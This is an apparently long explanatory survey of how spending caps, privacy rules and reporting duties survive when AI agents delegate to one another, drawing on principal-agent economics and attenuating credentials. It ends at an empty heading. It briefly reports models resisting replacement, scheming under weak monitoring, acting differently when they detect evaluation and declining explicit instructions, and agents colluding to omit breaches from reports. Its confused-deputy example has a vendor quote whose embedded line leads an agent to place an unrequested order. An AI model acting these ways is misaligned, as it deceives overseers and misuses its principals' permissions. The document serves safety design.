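# Keeping constraints and obligations intact when AI systems delegate to one another

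## What passes from one AI system to another when a task is delegated

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software to do things like search, edit files, send messages and place orders. Many agents can also hand part of a task to another agent, which can hand part of it on again. After two or three handoffs, the agent doing the work may belong to a company that the person who set the task has never dealt with. That person will usually have attached conditions to the task, but agents do not automatically pass these on.

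For example, a firm asks its agent, A, to buy 40 laptops from approved vendors for at most €60,000. No staff data may leave the firm, a security review must take place before any file is sent outside, and the firm wants to hear of any delay within a day. A delegates the price search to B, an agent run by another company. B then asks a third agent, C, to collect shipping quotes.

The firm is the principal, the party for whom the whole chain acts. When A hands the price search to B, A is the delegator and B is its delegate. B becomes a delegator when it brings in C. Each step is a hop, and the hops form a delegation chain. Writers on computer security often use "principal" more loosely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to five layers, from the human user and the company that runs the agent down to the tools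 that the agents call. The narrower sense, which comes from economics and law, suits the question of whether the firm gets what it asked for on the terms it set.

### Authority and permission

A's authority covers only what the firm assigned it to do, which is to buy 40 laptops, under the cap, from the listed vendors. Its permission is whatever the firm's purchasing system lets its account do, which may well be more. Suppose the IT department set up the account for purchasing in general, with an ordering limit of €250,000 and access to every supplier in the catalogue. If A orders a rack of servers, the system accepts the order and logs it as routine, although nobody assigned A to buy one.

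Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, uses sets to define the gap between permitted and assigned actions. Let P be the actions that the software permits and D, a subset of P, the actions that the instructions assign. A violation is any action in P but outside D that changes something. Kanchi argues that this gap is normal, not a configuration mistake, because organisations grant permissions by role and revise them slowly, while assignments change with every task, sometimes hourly. Human workplaces have the same gap. Kanchi's example is an engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked. The system allows the restart, but it still counts as an unauthorised change.

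Some credentials allow attenuation, which narrows authority at each hop so that a delegate never receives more than its delegator held. It is therefore debatable how wide the gap between what a delegate can do and what it should do has to be, but some gap will probably remain. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry group on digital identity, Bucci and Lu point out that rules, professional norms and personal accountability keep human employees from doing everything they could do. An automated system has fewer such restraints, so it needs an explicit check.

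The terminology is not settled. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call the assigned part a "grant" and use "permission" only for a single allowed operation in a policy. They agree with Kanchi that the availability of a tool does not authorise its use, and add that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. A may need to read the staff directory to work out who gets a laptop, but that does not mean A is allowed to send the directory to B.

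### Constraints and obligations

Some of the firm's conditions are constraints, which rule actions out. The one-day reporting rule is an obligation, which requires the delegate to do something. The security review is a precondition, an obligation the delegate must meet before it may take a particular action. The difference matters because the usual safeguard in software is an enforcement point, a program that checks each proposed action against a credential or policy and allows or blocks it.

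| The firm's condition | Type | What an enforcement point can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most €60,000 | Constraint | Refuse the order that would take the total over the cap |
| Approved vendors only | Constraint | Refuse an order to a vendor that is not on the list |
| No staff data leaves the firm | Constraint | Refuse a message in which a filter detects staff data |
| Security review before a file goes out | Precondition | Hold the file until the review is on record |
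| Report delays within a day | Obligation | Nothing directly: there is no action to refuse |

Ray (2026) proves a general form of this limit in *What Can Be Enforced?*, building on a result that Fred Schneider published in 2000 about ordinary programs. A gate that must decide on each irreversible action before it happens, and must never interfere with a complying agent, can enforce only safety policies, in which every breach happens at an identifiable point in the sequence of actions. The €60,000 spending cap is a safety policy because a breach always occurs at a particular order, which the gate can identify by keeping a running total and then refuse. Ray gives "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" as an example of a policy the gate cannot enforce. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment cannot be undone. If the gate blocks the payment, it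 also stops an agent that would have paid and then confirmed.

A duty with a deadline is slightly different. Suppose the day ends and C has sent no report. If the firm knew that a delay had occurred, it could at least detect the breach, but it still wouldn't have the report.

Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate has correct answers to the factual questions in the policy. Working out a spending total takes only arithmetic, but in Ray's account only a fallible classifier can judge whether a file contains personal data. So the firm's privacy rule is harder to enforce than its budget, even though both are constraints.

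*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested how well a single agent followed a plan in simulated procurement projects, with steps such as requesting quotations and selecting a vendor. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and brought up finished work again. A run succeeded only if the agent did every requested step that was due exactly once and did nothing else. With ten-step plans and the open model Qwen3-235B, running without step-by-step reasoning, the agent succeeded in 38% of runs when it had only the conversation and in 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. Telling it at each turn what the checklist implied raised the success rate to 84%, and adding a gate that refused wrong actions raised it to 98%.

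Most of the errors that remained with the gate in place were omissions. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 of them in the gated runs with this model. In 35, the gate wrongly blocked a step that was due, and in 16 the agent entered the wrong code or order number. In the other 17, the agent declined to act despite an explicit instruction to go ahead, a failure that blocking cannot fix. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in another test, enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

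One way around the problem is to turn an obligation into a precondition. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system for enforcing rules on agents as they run, and one of the rules it can enforce is an obligation that an agent must satisfy before releasing a document. Similarly, B could withhold C's payment until C files a status report. This gives C a reason to file a report, but it doesn't ensure that the report is true, and it has no effect if C never asks for the payment.

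### The brief, the tools and the credentials

Within a single product, the agent that splits up a task is called the orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are called sub-agents. This arrangement is common; the software developer Simon Willison (2026) listed seven coding products that support it. The orchestrator gives each sub-agent a handoff, which is the message, summary or plan the sub-agent works from. The sub-agent also gets a set of tools and, often, the use of credentials, which are digital tokens that prove to a service what the holder may do. According to the developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a sub-agent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation and receives only a single piece of text from it. Unless the developer lists specific tools, the sub-agent gets every tool available to sub-agents. It can also start sub-agents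 of its own.

If the firm stated its vendor rule early in a conversation with A, and A's brief to a sub-agent reads only "find the lowest price for 40 laptops", the sub-agent has the tools but doesn't know the rule. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) advises giving each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A careful orchestrator could include the vendor rule and the cap under "boundaries". The list has no obvious place for a duty owed back up the chain, such as reporting delays.

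Permissions can pass from one system to another without any text. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, says that sub-agents inherit the user's current sandbox policy, which limits what the software can access or change. Codex also reapplies any approval settings the user changed during the session, even if the sub-agent's own configuration file sets different defaults. So if a user has turned off approval prompts for A, they are also off for A's sub-agents, whatever A writes in its brief.

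The two routes are more separate when the agents belong to different companies. These agents can use a shared protocol called A2A (Agent2Agent). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A standardises a card that identifies an agent, a task, the messages about the task, and the resulting output. A would not see B's tools, memory, model or plan. A spending cap would travel inside a message as ordinary text or data. If B needs another credential partway through the job, the 2025 version of Google's A2A specification has the requesting side obtain it "out-of-band", through a separate channel.

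When the text and the credential travel by separate routes, they can disagree. If A's brief tells B to place the order but B's credential only allows it to read prices, the vendor's system refuses the order, which exposes the mismatch. If the brief tells B only to compare prices but the credential allows it to buy, nothing looks wrong until B buys something. Credentials also tend to leave out some terms altogether. Bucci and Lu observe that a credential may authorise a class of actions without capturing the conditions and purposes behind the original grant.

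### Three ways a term can fail

The simplest failure is that the delegator never passes on a constraint. For example, agent A tells agent B which laptops to price but leaves out the vendor list. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their tests in *MasDrift* around this possibility. They treat a request as a goal and a boundary around it, and at each handoff they classify a constraint as preserved, weakened or absent. The boundary is easily separated from the goal because the next agent needs only the goal to start work.

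An agent can also weaken a term when passing it on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the firm's security review. A reviewing agent notes that a vendor summary lacks the security approval it needs before anyone may share it. The handoff still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks for the summary to be sent anyway. The paper distinguishes information that remains available from information that still restrains action. It also divides a blocking condition into four parts, any of which a summary can lose and still look accurate: the instruction to stop, the unmet requirement, the party who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime.

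Constraints can weaken even when their wording doesn't change. If A tells B to use "approved vendors" without attaching the list, B may use its own company's list instead. If B finds laptops for €59,000 and C finds shipping for €1,800, each has stayed below the €60,000 cap, but the total exceeds it if the firm meant the cap to include delivery. If each party copies the reporting rule word for word, C has a day to tell B, B has a day to tell A, and A has a day to tell the firm. The firm may then hear of the delay three days after it arose, two days later than it asked, even though everyone followed the instruction they received.

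Finally, a delegate can receive a term intact and still disregard it. Kanchi's tests isolate this case by giving every agent a written record of which resources are its own, so a lost message cannot explain a violation.

From outside, these failures can look identical. An order for €63,000 could mean that A never passed on the cap, that the cap became "around €60,000" on the way, or that B read the cap and ignored it. Better handoffs help with only the first two. A good outcome is not much more informative, since an agent may stay within a limit it never received. Xu and colleagues call a run a "near miss" when the constraint has been lost but not yet violated. Obligations are even harder to diagnose, because silence from C may mean either that the one-day rule never reached it or that there is no delay.

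Constraint drift happens when a constraint loses force as it passes through memory, messages, delegation or tool use. Control loss is the broader term for the whole gap between what the principal intended and what the last system in the chain does, whatever the cause.

### Delegation as a transfer of responsibility

Current software passes text, tools and credentials from one AI system to another. Whether that amounts to delegation depends on the definition. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation narrowly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task on a user's behalf. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind define "intelligent delegation" more broadly, as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It includes clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and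 some means of establishing trust between the parties. On the narrow definition, A has delegated the price search as soon as B can run it. On the wider one, A has only split up the work unless B has also taken on the firm's conditions and is accountable for meeting them. The wider definition is a standard to aim at, and Tomašev and colleagues say that current approaches tend to fall short of it.

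One reason they give is the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without critical thought or moral scrutiny. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, and that a model complies with anything that does not trigger a hard violation. In a chain from A to B to C, a small mismatch of intent can then pass down unexamined, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Suppose half the firm's staff work from home, and A passes 20 names and home addresses to B for delivery. B forwards them to C, a shipping agent, with a request for door-to-door quotes. C receives addresses all day, and nothing in the message shows that these should never have left the firm.

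Tomašev and colleagues base this argument on analogy and on the way developers train models, and they do not test it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with agents that work across organisations, gives it some support by noting that language models tend to trust output from upstream and that developers do not generally train them to question a user's authority. As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should notice when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous enough to challenge or to refer to a human. The threshold is difficult to set, because if C queries every address, B gains nothing by delegating the collection of quotes.

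No gate can force C to report a delay, so someone has to monitor whether it does. The second delegation makes this harder, because A may have a contract with B, and B with C, while A has none with C and so no right to inspect its work. B may also prefer not to reveal its supplier to its client. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report, so that A monitors how well B monitors. This works only as far as A can trust B's checking, which they would have a third party certify. Companies that hire subcontractors already use flow-down clauses, which oblige a contractor to impose the same terms on its own subcontractors. With such a clause in its agreement with B's company, the firm could pursue that company if C ignored the one-day rule, but it would still depend on B to find out.

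## Economic theory: what a principal can secure through an intermediary

Economists have long studied what happens when one party hires another whose work it cannot fully see. They call this the principal-agent problem, and they use "agent" for anyone who acts for a principal, whether an employee, a contractor or a program. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, set out the usual distinction between hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information (adverse selection) exists before the agreement, as when B knows that its price data is a month old but takes the laptop job without saying so. Hidden action (moral hazard) comes afterwards, as when B checks two vendors and reports as if it had checked twenty. Both matter mainly when B's goals differ from the firm's. If their goals matched exactly, B would mention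 the old data and run the full search.

The standard remedy is to pay for results. Suppose a thorough search costs B €50 in computing and raises its chance of finding a price under €58,000 from one in three to two in three. If the fee is flat, B gains nothing from the thorough search. If the firm adds a bonus w for a price under €58,000, the thorough search is worth 2w/3 − 50 to B and the quick one w/3, so B has a reason to search thoroughly once w reaches €150. The firm then pays an average bonus of €100 for €50 of extra work, and it pays the additional €50 because it can't watch how B searches. Because the bonus depends only on the price, it gives B no reason to keep staff data inside the firm, and some reason to include a cheap vendor that isn't on the list.

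*Continuous–time incentives in hierarchies* (Hubert, 2020) describes a hierarchy as a series of interlinked principal-agent problems, in which each manager is an agent to the level above and a principal to the level below. In the model that Hubert extends, the principal sees only the combined output of all the workers minus what the manager paid them. The total can therefore be good even when one part is bad, and the principal has no direct way to identify that part.

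### Losses that multiply

The best-known model of a long chain applies even when everyone in it has the same goals. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, started from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. In one, a sketch of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version. Williamson argued that instructions going down a hierarchy, and reports coming back up, are distorted in the same way.

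Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. A hierarchy with n levels has n − 1 hops, so the bottom level satisfies a^(n−1) of the intentions at the top. If a is 90%, the fraction falls to 81% after two hops, 73% after three and about 66% after four. The chain from the firm to A, B and C has three hops, so at that rate C would carry out 73% of what the firm intended.

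For the firm's five conditions, the chance of losing at least one is more worrying than the average loss. If the 90% is the probability that any single condition survives a hop, and conditions are lost independently, each condition has a 66% chance of surviving four hops, but the chance that all five survive is only about 12%. The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a delegator that drops one condition may well drop the whole list, and one that copies the list will keep them all.

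Williamson's formula also assumes that every hop loses the same fraction, that the fraction stays constant over time, and that nothing lost at one hop is recovered later. The last assumption is much less reasonable for software than for word of mouth, because A can attach the firm's original request to its brief and B can forward the attachment, so that C reads the firm's own words. C may still misread them, but it doesn't inherit errors from A's or B's summaries. The 66% therefore illustrates how losses compound when each party works from the previous party's version, and the real figure for a given system has to be measured.

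When reports lose information on their way up to a principal, the principal's later instructions can get worse. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated a boss who gives orders and requests information on the basis of slightly garbled earlier reports. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 rounds of decisions, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered, even though the simulated worker was completely honest. An orchestrator that plans its next step from its sub-agents' reports is in the same feedback loop. However, the collapse depends on the assumption that poor questions do disproportionate damage, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn justify from Bartlett's work and later experiments on memory. When they instead made the quality of the worker's answers proportional to the quality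 of the boss's questions, control fluctuated but did not collapse.

Williamson argued that firms don't grow without limit because each added layer of hierarchy lowers the useful output per worker, until another layer costs more than it brings in. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that this depends on how supervision works. The height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the size of the firm if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, intuitively because they have to behave as if someone always is. If they can tell, loss of control may limit the firm's size.

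This reply is disputed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that it holds only under heroic extra assumptions, and cite a 1981 refutation by Camacho and White. The reply also concerns a different kind of loss. Calvo and Wellisz deal with employees who may shirk, whereas Williamson's loss affects even those who are willing but misinformed. Unannounced checks might deter C from ignoring the approved-vendor list. They would not give C the list if B never sent it, although a check might reveal that it was missing.

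Unannounced checks depend on the agent being unable to tell when it is being checked, and this is not guaranteed for AI agents either. Rauba and colleagues cite research in which models try to infer whether they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour accordingly. If C can distinguish a test order from a real one, the firm is in the less favourable of Calvo and Wellisz's two cases.

### Results travel further than methods

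Ouchi (1978), in *The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy*, used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare how two forms of control pass down a hierarchy in human organisations. The two forms were output control, which means measuring what people produce, and behaviour control, which means setting rules and procedures and watching whether people follow them. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi argues that local conditions determine how closely a manager supervises behaviour, so there is little reason to expect managers to supervise their subordinates the way their own bosses supervise them.

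The firm's conditions divide in a similar way. The number of laptops, the total price and the vendor's name appear on the invoice, so the firm can check them without knowing anything about B or C. The rule against sending staff data outside and the requirement of a security review concern how the agents do the work. An invoice for forty laptops at €58,000 would look the same whether or not C had a list of home addresses. If Ouchi's pattern carries over, the privacy rule is more likely than the budget to weaken as it passes from agent to agent.

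The principal could turn the security review from a method into an output by withholding payment until the delegate hands over a record of it. This works less well for the privacy rule, because nobody can prove that they didn't send a file somewhere.

I would not put too much weight on this carrying over, though.

 

Questionnaires record how people describe the control over them, not whether they followed a particular rule, and the departments' managers were people with their own styles. Software can apply one behavioural rule identically at every level if every level runs the same enforcement point. That is feasible within a single product, but when several companies are involved, each operator decides what to install, so the local variation that Ouchi found returns.

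### When an intermediary costs nothing

Later economists asked how much worse off a principal is when it deals with one contractor and leaves the subcontracting to that contractor, compared with contracting with everybody directly. Mookherjee (2006) surveys the answers in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*. The benchmark is a central arrangement in which all parties report what they know to the principal, who then tells them what to do. If communication is free, the parties don't collude and the principal can commit to the rules, this arrangement can reproduce the result of any form of delegation, so delegation can at best match it.

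Delegating through a contractor usually falls short because the contractor uses its position to its own advantage. Suppose a firm hires B to collect shipping quotes, and B can either do the work itself or hire C. B profits from the work it keeps, so it hands over less to C than the firm would like. B also knows what C charges and the firm does not, which lets B add a margin. If C's true cost is €1,000 and C and B can each add 20% because of what only they know, the firm pays €1,440. Mookherjee calls this a cascading of information rents, where a rent is the extra profit a party earns from private knowledge.

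Delegation costs the principal nothing, in the sense that it matches the best central arrangement, under these conditions:

- The principal can monitor dealings between the contractor and subcontractor, by seeing either what the contractor pays or how much of the work it does itself. The firm can then subsidise subcontracting enough to offset B's tendency to keep the work.
- Contracting runs from the top down. B must accept the firm's terms before it communicates or contracts with C, so that the firm can charge B in advance for the profit that B expects to make from knowing C's price.
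- The contractor is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit, and it can bear losses. Otherwise B would demand compensation for the gamble, or could not pay the advance charge.

Barring special cases, all of these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and none is easy to meet in a chain of AI agents. B may regard C's identity and prices as a trade secret. As a program, B can also request a quote from C before it answers A, and A would have trouble preventing this. B's operator may be a small company with few assets. McAfee and McMillan (1990) show in *Organizational diseconomies of scale* how such costs can limit the size of a firm, and the inefficiency in their model varies with the length of the firm's hierarchy. In Mookherjee's account, the crucial feature of the model is that the intermediary has limited liability and so cannot be made to pay for its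 advantage up front.

Mookherjee reports that the same conditions suffice for any number of layers, as long as the work divides cleanly into departments and subdepartments. The apparent conflict with Williamson arises because the two models leave out different things. Mookherjee examines whether the parties will act honestly on messages that are assumed to arrive intact, while Williamson examines how messages change along the way, without assuming that anyone is dishonest. In a real chain, the principal can lose control through both dishonesty and distorted messages.

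The benchmark, in which central control is never worse than delegation, ignores the cost of communication. Mookherjee identifies this cost as a reason to delegate. If B cannot tell the firm everything it knows about shipping, B may make better decisions than the firm could. Mookherjee and two co-authors found that delegation then beats the usual forms of central control, given the conditions above and a restriction on the form of the costs. If one of the conditions fails, central control can be better. An orchestrator that cannot read all of its sub-agents' material faces the same trade-off.

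B and C may also collude, and the risk grows if the firm subsidises subcontracting to overcome B's reluctance. B can then claim to have passed more work to C than it did, and C can confirm the claim in return for a payment. A separate monitor doesn't necessarily help, because the parties it watches have a reason to bribe it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, but this also leaves room for collusion, since both B and C may gain from leaving a breach out of the report.

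Theorists disagree about what collusion implies for delegation. Mookherjee describes a model by Baliga and Sjöström in which delegation is the best response to collusion over a wide range of cases, and one by Mookherjee and Tsumagari in which delegating to a supplier is always worse than central control. In the second model, a subcontractor under central control can reject a side deal and go to the principal instead, which strengthens its bargaining position against the contractor. A firm that gave C a direct way to report delays, or to say what it had received from B, would get some of this benefit without managing C's work.

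### Limiting what the intermediary may offer

A firm that cannot communicate with the last party in the chain may still be able to restrict the deals that its intermediary makes. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) works out exactly what such restrictions can achieve. In the laptop example, the firm is the principal, A is the intermediary and a vendor is the last party. The firm first specifies which menus of contracts A may offer. A, which has private information such as how badly the staff need laptops, picks one of the permitted menus. The vendor, which privately knows its own costs, then chooses a contract from that menu or declines them all.

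Call A's private information θ₁ and the vendor's θ₂. A rule Y assigns an outcome to every combination of the two, u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of A and the vendor, and o is the outcome if there is no deal. Theorem 1 states that the firm can achieve Y through delegation if and only if both of these hold for all true values of θ₁ and θ₂ and all false reports θ₁′ and θ₂′:

For A: E[u₁(Y(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁) | θ₁] ≥ max{E[u₁(Y(θ₁′, θ₂), θ₁) | θ₁], u₁(o, θ₁)}

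For the vendor: u₂(Y(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂) ≥ max{u₂(Y(θ₁, θ₂′), θ₂), u₂(o, θ₂)}

In words, A must do at least as well on average by taking part and acting on its true information as by pretending to have different information or opting out. The vendor must do at least as well in every case, even if it knows everything A knows. The only difference between the two conditions is the E, for "expected value", in A's condition.

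The vendor's condition is stricter because A's offer reveals A's information. Suppose a deal would leave the vendor €300 better off when the firm's need is urgent and €100 worse off when it isn't, and half of all orders are urgent. A central buyer that kept the urgency to itself could get the vendor to agree, since the vendor gains €100 on average. If A offers one menu for urgent orders and another for the rest, the vendor can tell from the menu whether the order is urgent and will refuse if it isn't.

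How much a principal loses by working through an intermediary depends on the problem. Thereze and Vaidya show that a seller can use an intermediary without losing any revenue, by combining a resale price agreement with a promise to buy back stock. At the other extreme, if the intermediary and the last party jointly own an asset, no restriction on menus guarantees that it goes to whichever of them values it more, although a central mechanism can guarantee this when their shares are similar enough.

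Their procurement result is closest to the laptop example. The intermediary, A, values each unit at b, while the principal, the firm, values it at v(b), which is never more than b, so A is too willing to spend. If q is the quantity and t the payment, A's payoff is bq − t and the firm's is v(b)q − t. Under a standard assumption about how b is distributed, the firm should let A offer any menu it likes up to a ceiling, and hold A to the ceiling when it would go higher. The firm has no reason to interfere below the ceiling because both want to buy any given quantity as cheaply as possible.

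Under further assumptions, the firm doesn't need to inspect the menus. It can publish a schedule of maximum prices, say €29,000 for 20 laptops, €44,000 for 30 and €60,000 for 40, and let A negotiate freely within those limits. A flat cap of €60,000 would allow A to pay €55,000 for 30 laptops, which the schedule rules out. If the firm will accept only exactly 40 laptops, the schedule has a single entry and is equivalent to the original cap.

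The further assumptions are that each extra unit costs the supplier more than the last and that expensive suppliers are more common than cheap ones. Vendors that give volume discounts violate the first assumption, but the more general result, with a ceiling on menus, doesn't depend on it.

All of this assumes that the principal can observe the downstream contract and enforce limits on it. Thereze and Vaidya state this assumption explicitly, and it is why their model excludes secret side deals. An invoice from the vendor might satisfy the assumption for price and quantity, but it would not show whether B had given C the staff directory as part of their arrangement. The theorem allows contracts to contain any term, including one about data, but the principal can restrict only the terms it can observe.

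### Whether the theory fits AI agents

Rauba and colleagues argue that the theory applies to AI systems whenever a supervising agent splits a task among others, because the agents then have unequal information and conflicting goals. Sub-agents receive different prompts and tools, and they do not automatically share what they find. The supervisor cannot read a sub-agent's reasons from its internal calculations, and the sub-agent's explanation may not match those reasons. Checking everything would also take so much of the supervisor's limited capacity that delegating would have little point.

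This part of the case is convincing, but a developer who runs all the agents in a product can record every message and tool call, so much of the hidden information is hidden only because nobody has time to read it. When the agents belong to different companies, the information is harder to get because B's operator can refuse to show it.

The claim about goals is harder to assess. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models acted against their operators, for instance when a simulated company threatened to replace them. They conclude that scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information to serve a misaligned objective, is a rational response to weak monitoring. A model that misbehaves now and hides it is a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well until it is trusted is a case of adverse selection.

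These experiments show that goal conflicts can occur, but not that a sub-agent comparing laptop prices has any goal that competes with the firm's. Williamson's model is a useful check because it produces control loss even when subordinates are perfectly loyal. If C used an unapproved vendor because B's brief omitted the approved-vendor list, giving C a better incentive would not fix the problem.

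The conflict of interest is much clearer one level up, in the company that operates the agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an operator that secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) to spend on a task. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens, then levels off. The client sees only the quality of the output and pays the operator a share of its value.

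The operator spends nothing on a model until its own share exceeds c/(Mk), where c is the model's cost per token, M is its maximum accuracy and k is the rate at which accuracy approaches that maximum. Usually the cheaper model becomes worth running first, and the operator switches to the better one only at a higher share. If the better model is expensive enough, the operator won't switch at any share. Sreenivas and Larson fitted this economic model to pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and found that simple learning programs playing client and operator settled on contracts close to the predicted ones.

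Paying by the token works less well because it rewards an operator for giving long answers and for quietly substituting a cheaper model. But even the better contract pays only for output quality. It would give the operator a reason to follow the firm's privacy rule only if breaking the rule lowered the measured quality, which it normally wouldn't.

Payment may not motivate the AI agent itself. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that real agents aren't rational by noting that developers train AI systems to optimise objective functions. That doesn't settle whether payment would work, because a model need not pursue its training objective when a client offers it money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) are more cautious in *Teaming Up with AI*, saying that AI agents' response to incentives is less clear than people's and depends on training. They also see an advantage, because a developer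 can program or train an AI agent's "utility" directly, which no employer can do with staff.

The direct evidence mostly suggests that offering models money does not improve their performance. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Promising a payment for each correct answer had no detectable effect on performance. However, the models were never actually paid, and they already solved some of the tasks almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement on those tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Mistral 7B, a small open model, was offered money, its self-rating before the task rose from about 81 to 85, while its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01.

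Some models do respond to payoffs when these are part of the task. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could either keep a local reward or protect another agent by making a query, at cost k, that uncovered a hazard in its task. Malenfant varied the agent's share of the team's reward. Querying was in the agent's own interest only if its share exceeded 0.35 + k. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its share was just below that threshold and always queried when it was just above.

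Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. This apparent generosity did not carry over to the full game, where the partner was not scripted. There Fable 5 acquired the information in 56% of cases when it was free and in none when the cost reached 0.40. A principal could not safely infer from either version how the model would treat a costly duty in another setting.

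The payoffs in Malenfant's game are numbers in a prompt, so a model that maximises them is arguably just following an instruction. Researchers are still working out what else might count as a reward. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test that tells models their winnings will determine extra computing power, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or money for a human. Legal liability could also be an incentive, but according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), it works on an AI agent only if it affects the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while operating. B would therefore have to tell C about any penalty for sharing staff data, and B can fail to pass on the penalty as easily as the rule against sharing.

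Rauba and colleagues concede that a "contract" with a language model is ill-defined. But the firm's contract with the company that runs B is clear enough, and so is what a fine would mean to that company. The fine can make a difference only if the company has the money to pay it and the firm can find out that C received the addresses.

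## Proofs about credentials that can only be narrowed

A fine works only after something has gone wrong. A credential can prevent some breaches outright, because the service that receives a request can refuse anything the credential doesn't cover, whatever B's or C's incentives are. Cryptographers have also proved that certain credentials can lose permissions as they pass from one holder to the next but can never gain any. Unlike the economic results, these proofs don't depend on how the parties respond to incentives. They cover a much narrower property, though, and they rest on assumptions that a real delegation chain can easily violate. (Security engineers usually call such a credential a token, which has nothing to do with the units of text that language models process.)

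### The confused deputy

These credentials address a problem older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, collected statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

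Hardy thought the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler held permissions from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

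An agent that passes its full credential down the chain recreates the problem. Suppose A gives B the firm's whole purchasing credential so that B can look up prices. C's delivery quote contains the line "to hold this rate, order the premium package now", and B treats the line as an instruction. B then uses the firm's permissions to place an order that C chose. The purchasing system accepts the order because the credential is valid, just as Tymshare's operating system accepted the compiler's licence.

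*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes that each agent act only under a credential made for the task at hand. If A had given B a credential for reading prices, the order would have failed however B interpreted C's message. But a credential doesn't prevent bad choices among the actions it allows. If B's credential covers orders from three vendors, C can still steer B towards the worst of them.

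### Permissions as an overlap

Attenuation is easiest to define as an overlap. Kuri (2025), in *Vouchsafe*, defines what a whole chain may do as the intersection of the scopes along it. Let S₀ be the set of actions that the firm's credential allows, and let Rᵢ be the set of actions that the role of the i-th agent calls for. Each agent then receives

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Rᵢ

and the last agent in a chain of n holds S₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ. An intersection contains nothing that is missing from any of its parts, so Sₙ ⊆ Sₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ S₀, however long the chain is. The relation ⊆ ("is a subset of") orders credentials from broad to narrow, and a hop can only move down that order or stay level.

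In the laptop example, the firm's credential might let A read prices from approved vendors and place orders with them. B's role is to compare laptop prices anywhere, but B gets only the overlap with A's permissions, which is reading prices from approved vendors. C's role is to collect delivery quotes and book couriers. C can get delivery quotes from approved vendors but can't book anything, because B had no ordering permission to pass on. If the approved list contains no couriers, C can't ask a courier for a quote either, and someone has to ask the firm for a wider credential.

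In Williamson's hierarchy, some of the principal's intentions disappeared at every hop. With attenuation, what disappears is permission, and the limits accumulate.

### How macaroons work

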